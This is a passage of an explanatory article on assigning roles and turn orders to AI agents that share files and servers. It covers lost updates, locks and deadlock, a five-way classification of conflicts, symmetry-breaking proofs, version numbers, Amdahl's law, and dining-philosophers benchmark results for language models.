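# Assigning roles and an order of action to AI agents that share an environment

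## Shared environments, conflicts, and what roles and order mean

Organisations have begun to run several AI agents on the same files, servers and records. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes, decides and acts without step-by-step human instruction. Most current agents run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agents' shared environment consists of the files, machines, resources and records that more than one of them can change. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a personnel agent that registers a new employee while other agents create the computer accounts and set up the pay. They warn that agents that are safe individually can still fail as a group, even when a single organisation controls all of them. Organisations can give each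 agent its own responsibility and fix the order in which agents act, as offices do with people, but how much either remedy helps depends on what has gone wrong.

### A lost update

Suppose a web service keeps its settings in a file with two lines, a timeout of 30 seconds and a limit of 100 users. Agent A's job is to raise the timeout to 60, and Agent B's job is to raise the limit to 500. They work at the same time, and each saves the whole file.

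| Step | Action | File afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the file | timeout 30, limit 100 |
| 2 | B reads the file | timeout 30, limit 100 |
| 3 | A saves its version | timeout 60, limit 100 |
| 4 | B saves its version | timeout 30, limit 500 |

A's change is gone because B, whose task didn't involve the timeout, wrote back the old value from step 2. This is a lost update, in which one agent overwrites another's change using an older copy. No error message appears, and both agents report success. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem between two programming agents, one speeding up a function while the other fixes a bug elsewhere in the same file. When Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, had four agents write to one shared entry at once, silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials.

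Language models make the problem worse because they are slow. Saving a file takes milliseconds, but as Yang and colleagues point out, a model may reason for seconds or minutes between reading and writing, and its copy can go out of date in that time.

Giving one agent ownership of the file prevents the loss. If only A may write to the file, B asks A to raise the limit, and A saves one version with both changes. The unit of ownership has to match what a save replaces. In the example, each agent already had its own line, but that didn't prevent the loss because saving replaces the whole file.

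Taking turns also works. A reads, edits and saves the file before B reads it, so B finds the timeout at 60 and saves 60 and 500. Each turn has to include the reading, because if both agents read first and then save in a fixed order, steps 3 and 4 run exactly as in the table.

### Roles that reserve work and roles that do not

Calling A the "performance engineer" and B the "capacity planner" would not have changed the four steps. Such titles are role labels, which tell agents apart but don't reserve any work for them. A task assignment is a rule that reserves named tasks, files or resources for one agent. People use the word "role" for both, which makes claims about roles hard to judge. Labels can still be useful, because agents with the same model, instructions and information tend to choose alike, a condition known as symmetry, so two of them may both act at the same time or both wait. Labeling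 one of them the "leader" makes it possible to use a rule such as "the leader goes first".

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, combines most of these pieces. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which one session leads a group of others. The lead is a coordinator, meaning the one agent, program or person that assigns tasks to the others or settles their conflicts. If it assigns the tasks before work begins, the group is a preassigned team. The other sessions can also pick the next free task from a shared list as they go, which makes them a self-assigning team. A software lock stops two sessions from claiming the same task, but it doesn't protect the files they edit. Anthropic therefore warns that two agents editing one file will overwrite each other, and advises giving each a different set of files.

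The same product lets users define a reusable role, such as "security-reviewer", and limit its tools. A reviewer with no way to edit files cannot overwrite them. However, the role does not reserve files for an agent, so two agents that both have editing tools can still make conflicting edits.

Agents can also work in separate copies of the environment, which Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends for sessions that touch the same files. The agent teams lack this protection, so the advice for them is to divide the files. Separate copies only postpone conflicts until somebody merges them. Ordinary merging software catches little besides clashing lines of text, as Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *CoAgent*. Nobody can fork and merge a live cluster of servers this way.

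### Turns, locks and deadlock

Sequencing means setting the order of agents or tasks so that each step can build on the results of earlier ones. The alternative is simultaneous action, in which agents choose at the same moment without seeing each other's current choices. A dependency graph can show the order for a larger job, with an arrow from task A to task B meaning that B cannot start until A is done. Likewise, in Claude Code's task list, an agent cannot claim a task until all the tasks it depends on are done.

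A lock lets only one agent at a time change a resource but, unlike a fixed order, doesn't set which agent goes first. Database designers settled the rules for locks decades ago, and *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) summarises them. A program takes a read lock before reading an item and a write lock before changing it. Several programs may hold read locks on the same item, but a write lock excludes every other program. If every program takes all the locks it needs, and takes no new one after releasing any, the result is always the same as if the programs had run one at a time in some order. This property is called serializability.

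Locks can cause deadlock, a standstill in which each agent waits for something that another holds. Suppose A and B both hold a read lock on the settings file and each now wants a write lock. Neither can get one until the other releases its read lock. Agents are prone to this because they tend to read widely at the start of a task. When Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of tasks designed to collide, locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 1.04 times as fast as letting one agent finish before the other started. With no coordination, the agents were about 1.5 times as fast as that same baseline, but only 13% of trials ended in a correct state.

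Even agents that are kept informed of each other's changes need an order. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. If both numbers start at 8 and the agents act once each, in turn, the first sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, and both are done. If each agent instead corrects its result whenever the other number changes, every correction triggers another and they never stop.

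Dividing up the work can also fail when no two agents write to the same thing, and Lyu and colleagues measured a case of this on a live server cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version, while agent B had to create a trial copy of one of those services for the next release. A drew up its repair list before the copy existed, so the list left it out. B read the service's version before A had repaired it, so the copy, which was due to receive users, got the faulty version. A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, but this ownership rule covered only what the agents wrote, and the fault came from what they had read. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided it. If A goes first, B copies a repaired service, and if B goes first, A finds the copy and repairs it too.

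### Five kinds of conflict

More generally, a conflict is a state in which the actions of two agents cannot both have their intended effect. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) sorts such conflicts into five kinds. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet standards body. The draft dates from June 2026, lapses after six months and counts only as work in progress. Three of its four authors work in industry, two at Huawei and one at Viavi Solutions, and the fourth is at the University of Oulu. The draft covers telecommunications networks and builds on earlier standards documents, but it does not count real incidents. Its scheme also works well for files and servers. The table puts the names in plainer words, and its examples for ordering and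 for standing rules are illustrations from outside the draft.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | No plan, division of resources or order satisfies both demands | One agent must keep a radio cell's data rate below 5 megabits per second, another must keep it above 8 |
| Soft contradiction | The demands pull against each other, and may or may not both fit | One agent must guarantee bandwidth, another must hold down its cost |
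| Ordering conflict | The result depends on who acts first, or on both acting at once | One agent backs up a database, another deletes its old records |
| Clash of side effects | The agents act on different things, and the effect of one action spoils the aim of the other | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, another turns on a power-saving feature that undoes the gain |
| Clash with a standing rule | An action runs into a policy or setting that is no agent's goal | An agent tries to open a network port that an administrator has blocked by hand |

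All five arise from acting. Janz and colleagues note that an agent that only observes and reports enters a conflict only through other agents that act on its reports.

### What an assignment or an order can remove

Assigning roles and setting an order of action both work best on ordering conflicts. Janz and colleagues recommend sequencing for these conflicts, with a priority or policy to decide who goes first. Somebody still has to pick the right order, since deleting the records before backing up the database would lose them. Assigning both tasks to one agent also works if that agent has the database to itself and carries them out in sequence.

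The case of the faulty copy doesn't fit the scheme well. Janz and colleagues define an ordering conflict as two agents acting on the same entity, but the agents in this case acted on different entities. Under that definition, the case looks like a clash of side effects, yet setting an order of action would have prevented it. For agents that read widely, the definition should probably include what an agent has read as well as what it changes.

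Soft contradictions are of two kinds. In the first, agents compete for a limited resource. For example, two agents that need the same eight processors can take four each if four are enough, or queue if their jobs can wait. Janz and colleagues list both partitions and priority queues as suitable. In the second, the agents' goals trade off against each other, as low energy use does against wide coverage. Dividing the work doesn't determine how much coverage to give up to save energy. For that decision, Janz and colleagues suggest negotiation or scoring the options on a common scale.

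Neither roles nor an order of action can resolve a direct contradiction between instructions. Suppose one agent is told to keep a server running and another is told to keep it off. If they take turns, the server goes on and off, and each agent succeeds only until the other's next move. If one agent gets sole control, the switching stops, but the other's instruction goes unfulfilled, and whoever assigned control has in effect chosen between the two goals. It would be more honest to make that choice openly, using one of the remedies that Janz and colleagues propose: refusing one request, sending it back to the person who made it, or ranking the two. The same applies to the three agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that had contradictory orders for one program.

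Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN*, reach the same view from a separate classification of conflicts in radio networks. Their system decides which small control programs should serve which of the operator's goals. They write that when two goals demand incompatible results, the conflict remains however the programs are assigned. This is more a definition than a finding, but it is useful that two groups made the same distinction.

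Splitting the work doesn't resolve conflicts caused by side effects, because the agents already work on separate things. Setting an order seldom helps when the effects last. The power-saving feature cancels the gain from the tilted antenna whichever came first. Putting the antenna and the power saving under a single agent could help, because that agent could weigh them together. Janz and colleagues include merged analysis and decision among their remedies for such conflicts, along with rehearsing actions on a simulated copy of the network and checking the results afterwards.

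A standing rule applies to every agent at all times, so changing which agent acts, or when, won't unblock the port. Either the rule takes precedence, or someone restates it as a goal that the system can weigh against its other goals.

Sequencing therefore removes one of the five kinds of conflict, and assignment removes most of that kind and part of another. We can't tell from this what share of actual conflicts the two tools prevent, because Janz and colleagues give no frequencies and say only that soft contradictions are the most common kind in operation. If they are right, roles and turns only partly help with many everyday conflicts.

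### Conflicts visible in the plans and conflicts that appear in operation

Janz and colleagues also distinguish between visible and emergent conflicts. Visible conflicts can be found by inspecting the instructions and plans before the agents act, such as a limit of 5 megabits against a minimum of 8. Emergent conflicts appear only when the system tries to meet all its goals together. In their view, this distinction tends to matter more than the five kinds of conflict when choosing a remedy. In the slides for a meeting in Vienna, *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination* (2026), they class hard contradictions, ordering conflicts and clashes with standing rules as mostly visible, and soft contradictions and side effects as mostly emergent.

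Their constructed example of an emergent conflict involves four programs in a mobile network that is expanding the capacity of one of its slices (a slice is a share of the network set aside for a particular service). One program makes the change. Another recalculates routes, which takes seconds to minutes. A third has already moved radio capacity from a neighbouring slice, in a fraction of a second, and a fourth is admitting users up to the new limit. Each program is doing its job correctly, but until the routes are updated, the neighbouring slice misses its delay target and some of its users lose speed. A strict order, with no new users admitted until the routes had settled, might have prevented this, but only if somebody had foreseen that the timings would interact.

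Assignments made in advance suit visible conflicts because somebody has to know that two agents will want the same file before reserving it for one of them. Janz and colleagues recommend a coordinator that divides resources or imposes turns when inspection can reveal the conflict and a defensible division exists. Even a visible conflict may be one that no assignment can solve, as with the two data rates, but inspection then allows a refusal before either agent has done any work.

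Conflicts between language-model agents are hard to foresee. Lyu and colleagues argue that dividing up the files requires knowing in advance what each agent will change, which is often impossible when plans take shape during the work. It is even harder to determine what an agent will read. Khan's *S-Bus* system reconstructs each agent's reading from its web traffic, but Lyu and colleagues report that it missed 74% of reads in one set of programming tasks. Ordering conflicts may therefore be mostly visible in advance among network controllers with declared scopes, but mostly emerge during the work among agents that search a whole code base before deciding what to edit.

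Li and colleagues built their system around this limit. Before deployment, it checks whether two control programs adjust the same setting or affect the same measurement. It treats clashes through undeclared links, such as a shared queue, only as risks, because the programs' descriptions don't show them. Incompatible goals can be detected before deployment only if they contradict each other directly. Otherwise, they become apparent only as one assignment after another fails. In a benchmark of ten cases, with five runs of each, they added a second agent that diagnosed failures after deployment and passed its findings back. With Qwen 72B, one of the language models they tried, this raised the number of cases that met all their targets by half and cut the average number of attempts by about a third. The improvement came from revising assignments that had failed in operation, which a team cannot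 do if its tasks stay fixed once work has begun.

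## What theory proves about roles and order of action

Some limits on assigning roles and turns are mathematical, so they hold whichever model the agents run on. Computer scientists worked out most of them decades ago for processors and robots. One such limit is that agents with nothing to tell them apart cannot reliably divide work, however well they reason.

### Why identical agents collide

Suppose several agents each pick one task from a list at the same moment, without exchanging messages. If two pick the same task, neither gets it. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often all the agents can pick different tasks if they draw independently from one shared probability distribution. Copies of one model with the same prompt are in this position, because every copy has the same odds of picking a given task.

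If two agents choose independently among K tasks, each picking task k with probability p(k), the chance that they collide is the sum of p(k)² over all tasks. Since the p(k) add up to 1, this sum is smallest when each of them equals 1/K, which gives K × (1/K)² = 1/K. The agents therefore pick different tasks with probability at most 1 − 1/K, which is 7/8, or 0.875, for eight tasks.

For more agents, if any two tasks have probabilities a and b and the other probabilities stay fixed, the chance that all N agents pick different tasks is A + B(a + b) + Cab. A covers the cases where no agent picks either task, B(a + b) those where one agent picks one of them, and Cab those where two agents pick one each. A, B and C depend only on the other tasks and are never negative. Replacing a and b by their average keeps a + b the same and never lowers ab, so it never lowers the chance that all agents pick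 different tasks. The best shared distribution therefore gives every task probability 1/K.

With even odds, imagine the agents choosing one after another. The first cannot collide with anybody, the second avoids the first with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. This gives the bound:

P(all different) ≤ (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

For five agents and five tasks, the product is 4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 × 1/5, or about 0.038. Adding tasks lowers the chance of a collision slowly, and five agents choosing among a hundred tasks still collide about one time in ten.

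Yuan and colleagues stress that the bound depends only on the numbers of agents and tasks. No prompt, model or randomness setting can beat it as long as all the agents draw from the same distribution. Agents that make no random choices do much worse, because they all choose the same task and collide every time. If they react to the collision in the same way, they collide again.

Random choice gets the work done eventually. Two agents need at least four steps to clear a list of eight tasks, and they finish in four only if they avoid a collision with eight, six, four and two tasks left. The chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.27. If they try again after each collision and always pick each remaining task with equal probability, they need about 5.7 steps on average, against eight for one agent working alone. That may be acceptable when a collision only wastes a step, but random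 choice is a poor remedy when a collision destroys somebody's file.

Giving agents different odds of picking each task reduces collisions, but Yuan and colleagues prove that a team is certain to avoid them only if no two agents could ever pick the same task. A rule that reserves each task for one agent meets this condition, but a label that only makes an agent more likely to pick some tasks doesn't. When work needs several agents at once, such as lifting a heavy object, they are sure to meet only if all of them are certain to pick the same object. A team with both kinds of work therefore needs a rule that distinguishes them.

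### Why talking is not enough

Agents cannot always settle their roles by exchanging messages. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical processors in a network such as a ring cannot choose one leader this way if they make no random choices. The processors all run the same program from the same starting state. In a ring, each one exchanges messages with its two neighbours.

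*Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes by Aspnes, gives a short proof. In the first round every processor sends the same messages, so every processor also receives the same messages and moves to the same new state. Since their states still match, the same argument applies to every later round. Whenever one processor declares itself leader, all the others do too.

Two identical agents that share a code base could have this problem even when they communicate in plain English. Each writes "I'll take the parser, you take the tests". Each then sees that the other wants the parser and offers to take the tests instead. The messages are informative, but after each exchange both agents are still claiming the same task.

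The processors also cannot break the symmetry by deterministically choosing distinct numbers for themselves. *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique* attributes this result, which holds for any network with this kind of symmetry, to Angluin. Whatever distinguishes the processors has to come from outside or from chance.

Coin flips can break the tie between identical agents, because one agent's flips will eventually differ from another's. However, they cannot guarantee a result by a fixed deadline. As Aspnes explains, if a program with coin flips always produced a leader within a hundred rounds, one could replace every agent's flips with the same prearranged sequence and get a deterministic program that does what Angluin proved impossible. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so this weaker limit normally applies to them. Small differences in speed may also break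 a tie, since the proof covers processors that move in step, but a designer cannot count on such differences.

Giving the processors distinct numbers in advance solves the problem, because they can agree that the largest number wins. In one method for a ring, each processor sends its number clockwise and passes on only numbers larger than its own. The processor whose number comes back to it is the leader. With n processors, this can take on the order of n² messages. Aspnes also describes a method that needs only n messages, in which the processor numbered i waits until round i × n to send anything and drops out if it hears from another first. The numbers then set an order of action, but the method can take much longer. In a ring of ten whose smallest number is 1,000, no processor sends a message until round 10,000.

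The same numbers can divide work. If there are at least as many items as agents, agent 1 can take item 1, agent 2 can take item 2 and so on, without colliding or sending messages. This works because a rule connects each number to an item. Without such a rule, the numbers are only role labels, and Yuan and colleagues' tests with agents called "Leader" and "Follower" confirm that a label alone may change nothing.

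This rule works only if all agents read the list in the same order. Suppose agent 1 sees the files as "config, parser" and agent 2 sees them as "parser, config". If agent 1 takes its first item and agent 2 takes its second, both open the config file. The agents can avoid this by sorting the names alphabetically before counting.

### Conventions and social laws

Research on teams of robots and programs turned this idea into a general method in the 1990s. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier considered agents that all want the same outcome but may have several equally good ways to reach it. Suppose agents A and B must restart two servers, north and south, one each. A can take north and B south, or the other way round. Both plans work, but if A follows one and B follows the other, they restart the same server.

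Boutilier's remedy is a convention that ranks the plans. The designer orders the agents and the actions, and these two orders rank the plans much as alphabetical order ranks words in a dictionary. If A comes before B and north before south, the plan in which A takes north comes first. Each agent separately works out which plan comes first and carries out its own part. Once both agents expect the convention to hold, neither gains by departing from it alone, because it would end up at the other's server.

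Agents can benefit from a shared rule even if their goals differ. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied social laws, which are rules that a designer fixes before anything runs so that many programs by many programmers can coexist. They proved results about the usefulness of these laws for mobile robots. A law such as "keep to the right" forbids some moves but leaves each robot free to choose its route. Similarly, a rule that each agent may write only to its own files restricts where an agent writes but not what it writes there.

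Such a law must forbid enough to prevent collisions while still letting every agent do its job. For example, a rule that lets only one agent edit the only configuration file is too strict if another agent's task requires a change to that file and it has no way to request one. Finding a law that meets both requirements is NP-complete in general, even given a full description of what the agents can do and which goals they may receive. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, although restricted versions are manageable.

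*Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) applies agreements of this kind to simulated robot soccer. Players can communicate without limit before the match and at half-time, but during play all 22 share one unreliable, low-capacity channel. Each team therefore sets its rules beforehand in what Stone and Veloso call a locker-room agreement, and every player carries an identical copy. The agreement contains formations with one role per player, the events that trigger a change of formation, and set plays for common situations.

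Stone and Veloso rejected giving each player a fixed role because such a team cannot adapt when a robot stops working. Their players swap roles during the match instead. This means players may disagree for a while about which formation the team is using, and each can be sure only of its own role. Stone and Veloso designed the players' behaviour to degrade gradually when this happens rather than fail outright. The team reached the semi-finals of the 1997 RoboCup, which had 29 entrants, and outscored its opponents 67 to 9 over six games. The score also depends on how well the players kick and pass, so it is weak evidence of how much the agreements helped.

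### Roles that narrow the choice

Conventions are hard to apply when there are many agents. To find the first plan in the ranking, each agent has to work out which joint plans are good, and the number of joint plans grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with ten possible actions each have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 joint plans. If roles limit each agent to three actions, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. With ten agents, the same restriction cuts the number from ten billion to about 59,000.

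Spaan, Vlassis and Groen, in *High level coordination of agents based on multiagent Markov decision processes*, define a role as a limited set of actions together with a policy for choosing among them. Such a role constrains an agent much more than a job title would, but it doesn't always reserve work for one agent, because two agents may hold the same role. The best plan using a limited set of actions can't be better than the best plan using all of them. If the best move in some situation is for a defender to shoot, a team whose defenders may not shoot will miss it. The designer accepts that loss so that the search for a plan finishes in time.

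A team of soccer robots reassigned roles during the game. Each robot calculated how well it suited each role and broadcast the figures. Every robot then ran the same procedure, which gave the most important role to the robot best suited to it, then filled the next role from the remaining robots, and so on. At two tournaments in 2001 and 2002, the robots changed roles every 2.5 to 3 seconds on average.

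Filling roles in order of importance is quick, but it can produce a poor team. Suppose robot X scores 9 as attacker and 8 as defender, while robot Y scores 8 and 1. If the attacker role is filled first, X attacks and Y defends, for a total of 10. Swapping their roles would score 16. The procedure makes sense only if a slightly better attacker matters more than a much better defender.

The shared procedure also needs all the robots to have the same figures. In a match that Spaan and colleagues describe, a robot called Ronald did not send its position to the others because its estimate was too uncertain. Its teammate Caspar, which had received no update for a while, calculated as if it were the only player left and took the most important role, chasing the ball. Earlier in the same half-minute, both robots had briefly taken the role of attacker with the ball, although only Caspar had it. Each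 robot followed the procedure correctly, but they had different information. The flexibility also helped the team when it lost its defender, because Ronald took over that role about five seconds later.

### Why numbered resources prevent deadlock

Dividing work helps little when agents need the same resources. The standard example is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised and researchers have recently also given to language models. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork first and hold on to it, none of them can get a second fork, and they are deadlocked.

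If the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and every philosopher must pick up the lower-numbered fork first, the philosophers can't deadlock. Philosopher 1 uses forks 1 and 2, philosopher 2 uses forks 2 and 3, and so on up to philosopher 5, who uses forks 5 and 1. The first four behave as before, but philosopher 5 must now start with fork 1.

The proof works for any number of agents and resources. Suppose there were a circle of waiting agents, in which each waits for a resource that the next one holds, and the last waits for a resource that the first holds. Each agent takes resources in ascending order, so the resource it is waiting for has a higher number than any it already holds. The numbers would then have to rise at every step around the circle and still return to the starting number. This is impossible, so no such circle can exist.

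Suppose all five philosophers reach out at once. Philosophers 1 to 4 pick up forks 1 to 4, and philosopher 5, who needs fork 1, waits with empty hands. This leaves fork 5 free for philosopher 4, who takes it, eats, and puts both forks down. Philosopher 3 can then take fork 4 and eat, followed by philosophers 2, 1 and 5.

The philosophers all eat, but one at a time. Two who are not neighbours could have eaten together, so a good timetable would have needed three rounds instead of five. The rule guarantees that somebody can always continue, but it does not guarantee speed.

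It also doesn't guarantee fairness, since a quick neighbour could pick up the same fork again and again while a slower philosopher waits. Fair turns require the system to keep some record of who is waiting. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, describes how Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard worked out what fairness requires in a simple case, where two processes share one resource and coordinate through a single shared variable. Two possible values, "free" and "taken", are enough to keep the processes from using the resource at the same time, but the variable needs at least three if neither process may be shut out. For n processes, with a limit on how often one may overtake another, Lynch and her colleagues proved that the variable needs at least n + 1 values.

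### Late writes and version numbers

Lynch also notes that no system can guarantee progress if processes may stop at any moment. Proofs about locks therefore assume that whoever holds a resource keeps working and eventually releases it. Software agents crash and stall, so designers often give locks a time limit. But when a lock expires before its holder has finished, two agents can use the resource at once, which the lock was meant to prevent. In the earlier example, A must raise the timeout in the settings file to 60 and B must raise the limit to 500. Suppose the lock on that file lasts 60 seconds.

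| Time | Event | File afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A gets the lock and reads the file | version 7: timeout 30, limit 100 |
| 60 s | A is still reasoning when its lock expires | version 7: timeout 30, limit 100 |
| 65 s | B gets the lock and reads the file | version 7: timeout 30, limit 100 |
| 80 s | B saves its change and releases the lock | version 8: timeout 30, limit 500 |
| 90 s | A saves its edited copy | timeout 60, limit 100 |

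B's change is lost, even though both agents asked for the lock and never held it at the same time. Making A check its lock before saving would make this less likely but wouldn't prevent it, because A could check at 59 seconds and then save after the lock expires.

Version numbers prevent an agent from overwriting a change it hasn't read. Every save must include the number of the version it started from, and the storage system accepts the save only if that version is still current. The system must compare the versions and make the change in one indivisible step. At 90 seconds, A tries to save a change to version 7, but the system rejects it because the current version is 8. A then reads version 8 and saves version 9 with a timeout of 60 and a limit of 500.

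Each accepted save is based on the version directly before it, so it can't overwrite a change that the saving agent had no chance to see. Version numbers don't prevent an agent from reading a change and then discarding it. The method doesn't need the lock, because agents can work at the same time and find out when they save whether they have to redo something.

An ordinary program can repeat a rejected save in milliseconds, but an agent that has reasoned for ten minutes may lose most of that work. The system rejects a save only when another has succeeded in the meantime, so some agent's save always succeeds. However, a slow agent among several fast ones may fail many times in a row.

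A version number also protects only the item that carries it. In the case of the faulty service copy, the two agents never wrote to the same item, so a check on written items would have accepted both agents' changes. To catch the conflict, the system would also have had to check everything each agent had read, including the list of existing services. The second agent to try to finish would then have found that something it relied on had changed.

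### How much time a team can save

An order of action makes some agents wait, and Amdahl's law gives the effect on speed. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply this old rule for computers to teams of language models. Suppose a job takes one agent one hour, and a fraction p of it can run in parallel. With s agents, the parallel part takes p/s hours and the rest still takes 1 − p hours. The speedup is the old time divided by the new one:

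speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For five agents and a job that is 90% parallel, this is 1 / (0.1 + 0.18), or 3.57.

| Share that can run in parallel | Speedup with five agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.57 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 |

If 20% of an hour-long task can be divided among agents, a team of five takes up five agents' time and finishes about ten minutes sooner than one agent would. The formula leaves out the time agents spend sending messages, waiting for a slow agent or repairing conflicts, so real teams will usually do worse than it predicts.

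Locks add to the serial part of the work, because the other agents must wait while one holds a lock they all need. Lyu and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.04 for two agents using locks, which matches Amdahl's formula when about 8% of the work runs in parallel. Deadlocks and retries caused some of the lost time, so the 8% doesn't measure how much of the tasks themselves could run in parallel.

The formula can also underestimate the possible speedup, because it assumes that nothing else happens while the serial part runs. In one job that Mieczkowski and colleagues gave their teams, ten subtasks form a chain and ten others are independent. They treat this job as 50% parallel. If all the subtasks take equally long, one of five agents can work through the chain while the other four do the independent subtasks. The job then takes ten steps instead of twenty, a speedup of 2, while the formula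 gives a maximum of 1.67. A dependency graph gives a safer limit, because no team can finish in less time than the longest chain takes, or in less than the total work divided by the number of agents.

### When a fixed priority order misses a solution

Ranking the agents is the simplest way to set an order. The highest-ranked agent plans first, as if it were alone, and each later agent plans around those before it. This is fast because each agent solves only its own problem, but it can fail to find a solution even when one exists.

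A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and a small bay beside cell 3. Robot X starts in cell 1 and must reach cell 5, while robot Y starts in cell 5 and must reach cell 1. In each step, a robot moves one cell or waits. The robots can pass each other only if one is in the bay while the other goes through cell 3.

If X has priority, it takes the shortest route and is in cell 3 at step 2. Y would have to be in the bay by then, but the bay is three moves away, through cells 4 and 3, so Y has no plan that works. The corridor is symmetrical, so X fails in the same way if Y has priority, and neither order gives both agents a working plan.

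A solution still exists. X waits for two steps while Y drives up to the bay, Y enters it, X passes, and Y comes out again. Both robots arrive within eight steps. The ranking doesn't produce this plan because the robot with priority would have to wait for the other, and a robot that plans as if it were alone has no reason to wait.

Planning for both robots together would find a solution. With six places, there are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to position two robots, which a computer can search instantly, but ten robots on a hundred cells have about 6 × 10¹⁹ arrangements. Planning for the robots one at a time, in order of priority, avoids that search but gives up the guarantee of finding a solution. The same thing could happen among software agents if the first agent restructures a shared module to suit its own task and leaves the next agent no workable way to add a feature. A small concession by the first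 agent could have let both finish their tasks, whereas reversing the order might only leave the first agent stuck instead.

### What the proofs take for granted

All these guarantees depend on agents following the rule. Tennenholtz (1998) notes that the theory of artificial social systems began with agents that obey whatever law the designer supplies. He adds that some laws may be irrational for an agent to follow if different designers build the agents. The convention for restarting two servers is fairly safe, since an agent that breaks it only hurts itself. A law that requires an agent to give up a scarce processor is less safe, because the agent might do better by keeping it.

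An agent with good intentions can also break a rule by misreading or forgetting it. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that language models, unlike the machines in the older theory, communicate in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. They add that the models' errors often concern meaning, whereas the older theory tends to assume well-defined faults such as a crash. An agent might read "take the lower-numbered resource first" and still take the higher-numbered one first because it looked more urgent.

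Ordinary software can enforce some rules even when agents don't try to follow them, as long as the agents can't bypass it. Storage that compares version numbers will refuse a stale save. File permissions can enforce ownership, and a lock manager can reject any request that is out of ascending order. A rule that exists only in a prompt, such as "agent 3 handles item 3", holds only when the agent follows it.

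The proofs also assume that somebody knows the resources and the dependencies in advance. An agent that holds resource 5 and discovers it needs resource 2 has to release 5, take 2, take 5 again, and check whether anything changed in between. Agents that explore a code base as they work will face this often. Applying Amdahl's law likewise requires knowing how much of a job is serial, and a dependency graph with a missing arrow may let an agent start too early. Numbering the forks works because a fork is plainly one object that two people cannot use at once. But two files with different names may both feed the same generated configuration, and if nobody has recorded that link, agents can take every lock in the right order and still undo each other's work.

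## Experiments on the order of action

The proofs suggest that identical agents choosing at the same moment will interfere with each other, and that taking turns should help. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this on language models using the dining philosophers problem, in which neighbours share forks and each agent needs two to eat. Copies of one model play all the philosophers, usually five. At each timestep an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. It can see whether its own two forks are free but not what the other agents are doing. After a meal, both forks go back on the table and the agent is hungry again. An episode lasts up to 30 timesteps but ends early if every agent holds exactly one fork, which counts as a deadlock.

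Under simultaneous action, all the agents see the same snapshot and choose before anything moves. When they take turns, each sees the table as the previous agent left it. The instructions and the four actions stay the same. Three models played 20 episodes each way with five agents and no messages:

| Model | Deadlocks, acting at once | Deadlocks, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
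| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |

With only 20 episodes, these rates are uncertain. GPT-5.2's 25% means five deadlocks, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 49%. A team that deadlocks 14% of the time would have no deadlocks in 20 episodes about once in twenty tries, so a measured 0% doesn't prove that taking turns prevents deadlocks. Claude's two figures differ by a single episode. Grok's drop from 14 deadlocks to 5 is harder to attribute to chance.

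### Why agents that choose together deadlock

The table can deadlock only if every agent holds its left fork or every agent holds its right. If one agent in a deadlock holds its left fork, the neighbour on that side can't have it and must be holding its own left fork, and so on around the table. In either case, no two agents reach for the same fork, so DPBench's rule that the lower-numbered agent gets a contested fork doesn't apply.

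A transcript with three copies of GPT-5.2 shows how the agents reach deadlock. At the fourth timestep, all three saw two free forks, reasoned that a consistent order would help, and took the fork on their right. They seem to have partly remembered the textbook remedy, a proven rule that puts the forks themselves in order, so that one philosopher has to start on the opposite side from the others. Taking the right fork first is consistent only in that every agent does the same thing, which causes the deadlock. DPBench's instructions don't number the forks, so the agents couldn't have applied the proven rule directly.

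A parity rule would also work, with odd-numbered agents taking the left fork first and even-numbered agents the right. An agent with only one fork is holding the one it had to take first, so with both kinds of agent at the table, they can't all be holding their left forks or all their right forks. Each agent needs to know only its own number and the rule.

Fewer agents did worse. With three copies of GPT-5.2 acting at once, 95% of episodes deadlocked, against 25% with five. The arithmetic of identical choices explains at least part of this. If each agent starts with the left fork with probability p, and they choose independently, the chance that N agents all pick the same side at an empty table is

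p^N + (1 − p)^N

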